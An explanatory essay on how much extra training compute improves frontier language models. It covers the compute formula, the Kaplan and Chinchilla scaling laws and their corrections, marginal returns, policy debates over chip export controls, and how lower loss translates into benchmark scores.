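# How much extra computing power improves frontier AI models

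## What does it mean to say that extra compute decides how good a model is?

In artificial intelligence (AI), compute means the arithmetic that computers perform to train or run a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 1e26 FLOP means 10 to the power 26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010.

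A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached by a given date. Developers, investors and governments often assume that whoever has more compute will have the better frontier model, and that any extra amount helps. This assumption combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Knowing what the compute is used for helps to separate them.

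### How training uses compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion of them. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early study of scale, used web text in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

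Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text. The training program compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. The pretraining loss is the average error on text the model has not seen, so lower is better.

After pretraining, the developer trains the model further so that it follows instructions and gets better at particular kinds of work. One method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and training adjusts it to produce more attempts like those that score well. Using the finished model is called inference. Inference compute includes the compute that many recent models use to write out their reasoning before they answer.

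Developers usually estimate pretraining compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, which makes the prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running sum. That takes two operations per parameter for every token. The backward pass works out how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations, or about four more per parameter for every token.

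For Llama 3.1 405B, N is 405 billion and D is about 15.6 trillion, so six times their product is about 3.8e25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) gives the same figure, which is almost 50 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model.

Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, can perform 1.9e20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, the Llama run would occupy 10,000 such chips for about 20 weeks. In practice it would take longer, because the chips never all run at full speed without a pause. Writers use "FLOPs" for both a chip's speed (FLOP per second) and a training run's total (FLOP), which are different quantities. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article on Chinese chips, uses it for speed, while *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses it for the total.

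Many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. For these models, *UberWeb* counts only the parameters active for each token. The formula also leaves out everything after pretraining. This hardly mattered in 2024, when Heim and Koessler put later training at around 1% of pretraining compute in most cases and advised regulators to ignore it. A recital of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, counts later training and the production of artificial training data as well. Developers have since begun to use far more compute for RL, so figures for a recent model's "training compute" may differ noticeably depending on what they include.

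Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 810 billion operations per token. The compute that trained the model could instead have produced about 47 trillion tokens of output. A developer with a fixed stock of chips must divide them between training and inference, and the division affects which model it builds.

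The formula allows many combinations of size and data for the same compute budget. For example, a model with twice the parameters and half the tokens needs the same compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) defines the compute-optimal combination as the one that gives the lowest loss for the budget. Meta's Llama Team judged its 405-billion-parameter model to be roughly compute-optimal, but trained the smaller Llama models well past the compute-optimal point because small models are cheaper to run. By the token counts in *UberWeb*, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 39 for the 405-billion-parameter model. So even within one family of models, total training compute does not fully determine how good a model will be.

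### Total, average and marginal returns

Charts of training compute nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the amount by ten, because the amounts vary so widely. Among the older models whose compute *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models (2022)* lists, the smallest took about 3e18 FLOP and the largest, Google's PaLM, took 2.5e24. On an ordinary axis one metre long with Llama 3.1 405B at the far end, OpenAI's GPT-3, at 3.1e23 FLOP, would sit 8 millimetres from the start, and the smallest model would be too close to zero to distinguish.

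Another reason, more important for the argument, is that performance seems to depend more on how many times compute is multiplied than on how much is added. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, going from 1e24 to 1e25 FLOP improves a model as much as going from 1e25 to 1e26, although the second step adds ten times as much compute.

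Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a hypothetical score. A developer that has gone from 1e20 to 1e25 FLOP has gained 50 points, an average return of 5 points for each 1e24 FLOP used. But the next 1e24 FLOP increases compute by only 10% and adds 0.4 points. This is the marginal return, the improvement from a small addition of compute when everything else stays the same. For a developer already at 1e26 FLOP, an extra 1e24 FLOP adds 0.04 points.

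Compute can therefore account for an enormous total gain even when the next purchase of chips adds very little. People who cite the history of AI as a reason to buy more chips are often relying on that total gain, when the decision depends on how much the additional chips would add.

The condition that "everything else stays the same" also needs qualifying, because by the formula above, extra pretraining compute has to go into more parameters, more tokens or both. Kaplan and colleagues found that performance improved predictably when the two grew together, and that returns diminished when only one grew. Talking about the marginal return to compute therefore means assuming that the developer divides the extra compute sensibly between the two and has suitable text to train on.

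### Three separate claims

The general belief in compute contains at least three claims:

- Claim A: any extra compute improves a model.
- Claim B: at present, compute improves models more than the same spending on data, methods or people.
- Claim C: no developer can reach or hold the frontier without compute comparable to its rivals'.

Claim A requires only that the marginal return be above zero. Claim B compares what the next dollar buys depending on what it is spent on, so it can be true for one developer and false for another. Claim C is about necessity, so it would be false if a single developer reached the frontier and stayed there with much less compute than its competitors.

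Suppose two invented developers, North and South, are compared on the same score as before. North has trained a model with 1e26 FLOP, and it scores 70. For $10 million, North could either buy 10% more compute and gain 0.4 points, or remove duplicates and junk from its training text and gain 2 points. South has only 2e25 FLOP, a fifth of North's compute. With North's methods, South's model would score 63, but South's researchers have found a better way to train that adds 8 points, so it scores 71.

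Extra compute would help both developers, so claim A is true. Claim B is false because North should still spend its money on data. Claim C is also false, because South is ahead despite having a fifth of the compute.

Now suppose that North learns South's method a month later. North's score rises to 78, which puts South 7 points behind, and South no longer has an advantage to make up for its shortage of chips. Claim C begins to look right again, although North would still gain more by spending its next dollar on data. Whether compute is necessary at the frontier therefore depends partly on how quickly methods spread between developers, which makes it a question about secrecy and staff as much as about chips.

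### Who relies on these claims, and who disputes them

The general view owes much to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. In chess, researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that needed much more computation displaced systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation, which lets methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that cannot.

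Sutton's essay advises researchers on which methods to choose, given that compute will grow for everybody. People often cite it for more than that, but it does not measure how much a small addition of compute helps or discuss a developer with fewer chips than its competitors. Sutton even grants that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, which is hard to reconcile with claim B for anyone planning next year's budget. The two methods he recommends, search and learning, are also products of research.

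In April 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote to the US Department of Commerce to support limits on the export of advanced chips. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) starts from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute, and concludes that compute is "an essential ingredient to leadership in AI". This argument goes from a version of claim A to a version of claim C. It needs a further premise to connect them, because a scaling law describes what happens when a developer adds compute to a given method, and a rival may have a different method.

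As evidence for the connection, Anthropic quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power of American ones for the same results, and perhaps four times as much after accounting for less efficient use of data. This is good evidence that DeepSeek felt short of chips. It is also evidence that differences in methods and data can change the compute needed for the same results by a factor of four, so a developer that closed those gaps would need fewer chips.

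Other supporters of claim C apply it only to the moving frontier. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says that pushing the frontier forward takes ever more compute, while reaching any fixed level of capability takes less and less. By his account, a developer with few chips can match last year's best model without ever taking the lead. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* also favours restrictions but concedes that Chinese developers have built globally competitive models with a fraction of the American compute. It bases its case on the chips a company needs to serve a model to users around the world.

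The disagreement became public in April 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia. Patel defended claim A almost word for word, saying that there is no key threshold and that "any marginal compute is helpful". Huang did not deny that more compute is better, and said that the United States should always have more. But he said that most advances in AI came from algorithms, which can bring tenfold gains while chips improve by about 25% a year. He added that China already had enough compute to train the models that worried Patel. These are objections to claims B and C, so Patel and Huang were partly arguing about different claims. Anthropic and Nvidia also have money at stake, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell them chips.

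Past progress alone cannot show whether Huang is right about algorithms. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts, attributes recent progress to a combination of more compute, better algorithms and better data, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. When all three improve at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

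Lawmakers also use compute thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 1e26. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. For that purpose, compute only has to correlate roughly with capability across models for now. They accept that better algorithms will weaken this correlation.

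In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that nearly every major rule on frontier AI assumes that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capability, and that this assumption is already starting to fail. By January 2025, leading developers had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. If larger runs stopped producing worthwhile gains, Caputo expected more companies to catch up with the leaders, and the legal thresholds and chip controls to lose much of their force.

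This criticism applies specifically to pretraining compute. Caputo allows that developers may find new ways to use chips to improve models, through longer reasoning at inference, synthetic training data or automated research, and that companies with a lot of compute would then keep their advantage.

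## Why should any extra training compute improve a model?

Claim A, that any extra compute improves a model, rests mainly on scaling laws. To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's pretraining loss, and fit a formula to the results. They then use the formula to estimate the loss of a model much larger than any they have trained. Two such studies, from 2020 and 2022, shaped how developers use compute. In both studies, more compute lowered the loss, but their conclusions about how to use that compute differed.

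### The first scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The parameter counts excluded the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and this later caused confusion.

Over this range, the loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as a shortage of the other two did not limit it. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Ten times the compute, allocated as well as possible, multiplied it by about 0.89. The model's shape mattered much less. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

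By these laws, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. Several developers built models along those lines. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but their developers trained all three on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their own laws had to fail. Their recommended amount of text grew so slowly with compute that the compute law eventually predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6e23 FLOP and a trillion parameters, though they warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Llama 3.1 405B used about 44 times that much compute, so frontier models passed that point years ago.

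### Why the second study disagreed

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They looked for the best division of compute in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
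- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each. Plotted against size, the loss formed a valley, and its lowest point marked the best size.
- They fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs.

In the 2020 study, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73. The three new estimates of that exponent were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about three times as many of each.

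To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which lowers the loss by itself, so the new division of compute may not explain all of the improvement. The team had only these two large runs to compare.

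Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually follow a schedule that raises the rate gradually at the start of training and lowers it later. The 2020 study had used the same schedule for nearly all its runs, whatever their length.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation with over 900 training runs. They first imitated the 2020 set-up and, on one large collection of web text, got an exponent of 0.84. They then corrected one thing at a time:

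| Correction | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| None (2020 set-up) | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

The explanation from 2022 therefore accounted for very little of the gap. Leaving out the last layer had understated compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. The warmup lasted for most or all of the small models' ideal training time. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reaches a similar conclusion, mainly from simulated training runs. It uses the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes in the 2020 study, leaves out the embeddings, and gets an exponent close to 0.73.

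The two studies disagreed mostly because of how the first one counted and tuned its small models. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better optimizer settings lowered the loss considerably for small runs but only slightly for large ones. Badly tuned small runs therefore make the curve of loss against compute look steeper than it is, and anyone who extends it will expect too much from extra compute.

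### The formula and its corrected numbers

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has become the standard scaling law for pretraining:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the loss that comes from having only N parameters. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
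- B/D^β is the loss that comes from training on only D tokens. B and β play the same roles as A and α.

The last two terms make up the reducible loss. Nobody knows the true value of E. Mint's *Explained* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that OpenAI does not know how much inherent randomness its test text contains.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on training large models, gives an intuition for why more parameters and more text keep helping. A model learns very common patterns first, then rarer and more complicated ones. A larger model can hold more of these patterns, and a larger collection of text contains the rare ones often enough for the model to learn them. But learning a rare pattern improves few predictions, so each improvement is smaller than the one before. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison,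 2026) connects the formula to a mathematical version of this idea, a linear regression in which the importance of each further feature falls as a power law.

The numbers first published with the formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. Their fit to 240 runs is:

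L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fit had a lower floor, 1.6934, and a much smaller exponent for data, 0.2849, which the paper had also rounded to 0.28. One of the lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. One sign of the error was that the original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team's other two methods and Chinchilla itself pointed to about 20, as the refitted formula now does. Another was that the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required around 600,000 training runs.

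### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has a fixed compute budget C. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D. If the developer makes the model 1% larger, the text has to shrink by about 1%. The size term, A/N^α, then falls by about α percent, while the data term, B/D^β, rises by about β percent. At the best division these two changes cancel exactly, because otherwise the developer could lower the loss by moving a little compute one way or the other. This gives the condition:

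α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives the best model size, and the best amount of text follows from it:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

Here G is a constant, equal to (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Putting this N into the size term shows that A/N^α shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). By the condition above, the data term is always α/β times the size term, so it shrinks at the same rate. The whole reducible loss, R, therefore follows a simple power law, in which K is another constant:

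R = K × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the refitted exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136, or about 0.178. Multiplying compute by 1.1 therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 1.1^(−0.178), or about 0.983. So 10% more compute cuts the reducible loss by about 1.7%, doubling compute cuts it by about 12%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 34%. Halving the reducible loss takes nearly 50 times the compute.

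These figures depend only moderately on the fit. The cut from a tenfold increase in compute would be 32% if both exponents were one standard error lower and 35% if both were one standard error higher. With the original, faulty exponents, it would be 30%.

The gain from one further FLOP is the slope of the curve, 0.178 × R/C. The slope is positive for every value of C, so under the formula extra compute always helps. But the gain shrinks as C grows, because R falls at the same time, and each tenfold increase in the budget makes it about 15 times smaller. The table shows the gain at three budgets, calculated from the refitted formula. The two larger budgets are far above those of the runs used for the fit.

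| Budget (FLOP) | Best model size (parameters) | Best amount of text (tokens) | Reducible loss | Gain from 10% more compute | Gain from a further 1e22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 | 9 billion | 184 billion | 0.324 | 0.0055 | 0.038 |
| 1e24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 0.0024 | 0.00025 |
| 1e26 | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.063 | 0.0011 | 0.0000011 |

An extra 1e22 FLOP lowers the loss more than 30,000 times as much for the developer with the smallest budget as for the one with the largest. Each tenfold increase in compute also lowers the loss by less than the one before. Going from 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP lowers it by 0.109, while going from 1e25 to 1e26 lowers it by only 0.032. Under Altman's rule, by contrast, every tenfold increase adds the same amount of intelligence. Both could be true if small reductions in loss matter more when the loss is already low.

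The 2020 exponent for compute, 0.050, looks much smaller than 0.178 because the 2020 law had no floor, so its exponent described the total loss. In the refitted formula, the total loss falls with an exponent of about 0.051 around 1e20 FLOP, close to the 2020 figure, but only 0.013 at 1e24 FLOP, where the floor makes up 93% of the loss. Extending a law without a floor from small runs to frontier runs therefore overstates the gain several times over. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving E out when fitting the curve leads to severe underestimates of the exponents.

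### The argument for any extra compute

The step from these formulas to Patel's statement that any marginal compute is helpful needs four premises:

1. The scaling law still holds beyond the range of the runs behind it.
2. The developer increases model size and fresh training text together.
3. The developer tunes the training method well at the new scale.
4. A lower loss means a more capable model.

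If all four are true, any extra training compute makes the model more capable, although the gain may be tiny. If one of them fails, extra compute may still help, but the scaling law no longer implies that it will.

The formula is built on the assumption that extra compute always lowers the loss, so fitting it to data cannot test that claim. Both of its reducible terms shrink as N and D grow, whatever positive numbers the fit produces, so the fitted curve can never turn upwards. The experiments support the claim only over the range that researchers tried, where well-tuned models with enough text had lower losses when they were larger and trained for longer.

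The argument assumes that developers have enough fresh text, which is already demanding at the frontier because the best split of 1e26 FLOP between model size and data requires about 16 trillion tokens. Loss also tracks capability less closely than the argument requires. The remaining questions are about training itself, namely whether the scaling law holds for larger runs and whether developers can keep their methods well tuned at that scale.

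### Does the law hold for larger runs?

Researchers usually test a scaling law by fitting it to small runs and checking how well it predicts larger ones. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) does this with the Chinchilla data. A power law fitted to 221 runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters predicted the losses of the larger models with an average error of 1.3% to 2%, and a more flexible curve reduced the error to 0.8%.

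Li and Maddison found that the Chinchilla formula described the data well when they fitted it to all the compute budgets at once. When they fitted it only to low-compute runs, it was noticeably worse at predicting runs with 50 times more compute, and its errors grew as the gap widened. Their own model predicted losses for runs with up to 1,000 times more compute than those it was fitted to. But their largest runs used about 6e19 FLOP, more than 600,000 times less than Llama 3.1 405B, so these results are weak evidence about frontier models.

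Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, traced part of the error to the plus sign between the size term and the data term. Adding the terms means that extra parameters help by the same amount however much text there is. In the experiments, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. The team, at Meta, therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a further power, k:

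L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On Meta's set of runs, the new form cut the average error for the three largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a second, larger set of runs, the corresponding error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, so the new form is not clearly better at long range.

In principle, the change makes little difference to the return to compute, because the reducible loss still falls as a power of compute, with k times αβ/(α+β) as the new exponent. It matters much more for how to divide compute between model size and training data. At frontier budgets, Videau and colleagues found a 100-fold difference between the two formulas in the best number of tokens per parameter. A developer could therefore be confident that more compute will lower the loss and still badly misjudge how large a model to train and on how much data.

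Other researchers also disagree about how far to trust the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* argues that it has no theoretical basis and fits worse than a small neural network trained on the same results. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that ordinary choices about set-up and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice on dividing compute still held after deliberate changes to the original analysis.

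The strongest public evidence that loss can be extrapolated to larger runs comes from Marin, an open research project. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page describing one of its models, reports a forecast for a run of 1e23 FLOP with 25 billion parameters. The project published the forecast before it knew the result, based it on runs that had used 300 times less compute, and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Predicting how one training recipe scales, as Marin did, is easier than finding a formula that covers every combination of model size and data, and it is the kind of forecast a developer needs before a large run.

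Even so, 0.2% is about as large as the gain from a small addition of compute. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, 10% more compute at 1e23 FLOP lowers the total loss by about 0.18%. Forecasts like Marin's are good evidence that multiplying compute lowers the loss, but they are not precise enough to confirm the gain from adding a few percent. People infer that gain from the smoothness of the curve.

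The loss of frontier models has kept falling. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. OpenAI measured these losses on its own test text, so they are not comparable with the Chinchilla losses. The decline shows that the loss had not yet reached its floor, but it cannot confirm the exponent for compute because it also reflects several years of better methods and data.

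GPT-4.5 is the best-known apparent counterexample. OpenAI released this very large model in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, below the earlier GPT-4o's 0.904, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. The larger run did predict text better, as a scaling law would predict. GPT-4.5 disappointed because o3, which had a higher loss but much more reinforcement learning, was more capable. GPT-4.5 is therefore evidence against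 treating loss as a measure of capability, but not against the scaling law for loss.

### Can developers keep the method well tuned?

A scaling law describes well-tuned training runs. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) points out that fitting the Chinchilla law properly requires good training settings for every combination of model size and amount of data, and that the law does not predict the loss of a run with bad settings. Researchers can try many settings on small models, but a single frontier run may occupy thousands of chips for months, so developers have to extrapolate the settings from small runs, just as they extrapolate the loss.

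Small mistakes in these settings can waste a lot of compute. At 1e24 FLOP, the refitted formula gives a total loss of 1.96, of which only 0.14 is reducible. A fault that raises the total loss by 1% raises the reducible loss by about 14%, as much as halving the compute would. A fault that raises the total loss by 0.12% cancels the gain from 10% more compute.

Companies have made larger mistakes than that in dividing compute between parameters and text. According to the refitted formula, Gopher had so many parameters for its amount of training text that a well-divided run would have reached the same loss with about 43% of the compute. MT-NLG had even more parameters relative to its text. Based on its size and data, it used nearly 1.5 times as much compute as Chinchilla, yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla beat it on nearly every test they compared. Capable teams built both models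 and divided their compute according to the best scaling law of the time.

Other faults appear only when a model becomes large. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes several, although its author warns that much of the essay is practical experience that theory does not yet explain well. In one example, a programming error lets a trace of the next token leak into the model's input. A small model cannot exploit the leak, so its training looks normal, but a large model learns to use it instead of learning to predict, and collapses. In another, the numbers passing through a network tend to grow as its layers get wider, so a design that is stable at one size can become unstable at the next. The essay concludes that scaling works only under certain conditions, which can stop holding as training runs grow.

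A training recipe can remain usable at a larger scale but become less reliable. When the Marin project moved from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, it began by scaling up its existing recipe. Marin reports that training went broadly as expected for about 70,000 steps, but with many more loss spikes than before. These are sudden jumps in the loss, and a bad one can undo part of the training.

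Developers can fix most of these problems, but the fixes take compute and skilled people. Porian and colleagues found that their search for good settings used about as much compute as the experiments for the scaling law. Developers therefore have to use part of a larger budget for fixes that make the rest of it useful.

The likely gain and the risk of new faults both depend on the size of the increase. Adding 10% more compute to a working recipe hardly changes the scale, so new faults are unlikely, but the expected gain is so small that a minor error elsewhere could hide it. A tenfold increase should produce a gain that is easy to measure, but it requires training at a scale where nobody has tested the recipe.

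## Does a model that predicts text better also do more?

The case for extra pretraining compute depends on whether reducing a model's loss, its average error on unseen text, also improves its ability to do the tasks people want it for. Developers usually measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and report the percentage the model gets right. The same fall in loss can add many points to one benchmark score and none to another, depending on how hard each benchmark is for that model.

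### The S-shaped curve

Benchmark scores plotted against the logarithm of training compute tend to form an S-shaped curve. Scores stay near the level of guessing while the tasks are too hard, climb steeply over the next few tenfold increases in compute, and flatten near the top. Scores on MMLU, the exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, have gone through all three phases. Guessing would score 25%, and the newsletter Understanding AI gives scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

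One reason for the flat start is that many tasks take several steps, all of which have to be right. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. With an 80% chance per step, it solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. The first improvements in accuracy per step therefore hardly affect the score.

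A common formula for the whole curve is:

score = F + H × σ(a + bz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

- z is the logarithm of compute to base 10, so each tenfold increase adds 1 to it.
- F is the score at the bottom of the curve, often the level of guessing.
- H is the height of the climb from there to the top.
- a sets where the climb happens, and b sets how steep it is.

The table applies this formula to an invented benchmark with a bottom of 25%, a top of 95%, a midpoint at 1e24 FLOP and b equal to 2.

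| Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Gain from 10% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1e22 | 26% | 0.1 points |
| 1e23 | 33% | 0.6 points |
| 1e24 | 60% | 1.4 points |
| 1e25 | 87% | 0.6 points |
| 1e26 | 94% | 0.1 points |

On this benchmark, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute first grows and then shrinks, while in the refitted Chinchilla formula each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Going from 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP lowers the loss by less than going from 1e22 to 1e23, but it adds 27 points to the score instead of 7. A model's skill can therefore improve quickly while its loss improves slowly. The score levels off at the top because no model can exceed the maximum, so a model that has stopped improving on one benchmark may still be improving on a harder one.

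Forecasters use this relationship in two ways. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compare "one-step" methods, which predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, with "two-step" methods, which first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. Within a single company using one training method, such forecasts can span large differences in compute. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had reliably predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Such predictions don't cover every aspect of performance, because a forecast of the loss does not give the position of the S-curve for every task.

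### What score can a given amount of compute reach?

To fit such a curve, researchers need scores from models trained with very different amounts of compute. Training models for this purpose is expensive, so in 2024 Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use models that other people have already released. These models also differ in their data, design and later training, so models with the same compute can have very different scores. But a few underlying factors account for most of the variation across benchmarks, which makes the models easier to compare.

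Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, built on this approach but looked for the best score, instead of the average, that a developer with a given pretraining budget could expect to reach after training the model further with the methods of the day. They used about 5,000 models with existing results and tested roughly 2,400 more, released up to March 2026. All the models had weights that anyone could download, and many were versions of the same pretrained model.

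For each amount of pretraining compute, the team estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. They didn't use the highest score because outliers were common. Their fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models are above it. An S-curve fitted this way predicted later models' scores at least as well as a more flexible curve.

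To see whether these ceilings moved, the team divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and checked it against the models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling at 1e24 FLOP | Did the ceiling move? |
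|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Somewhat, early on |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, in a harder version of MMLU | 56% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 54% | Yes, upwards |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 54% | Little |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Little |

This test is fairly easy to pass. The share of models below a ceiling can never exceed 100%, so a ceiling that is far too high misses the target by only 2 points. Even a flat line, which doesn't vary with compute, missed by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The test is better at detecting a ceiling that is too low, as it would be if new methods let developers get more from the same compute. For most of these benchmarks, there was little sign of that over successive periods of a few months.

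The old ceilings still held on most benchmarks for newer models, released up to March 2026. Mathematics was the clear exception, with newer models exceeding the ceiling for MATH Level 5. The improvement was mainly among high-compute models, with little evidence of it among those with small compute budgets.

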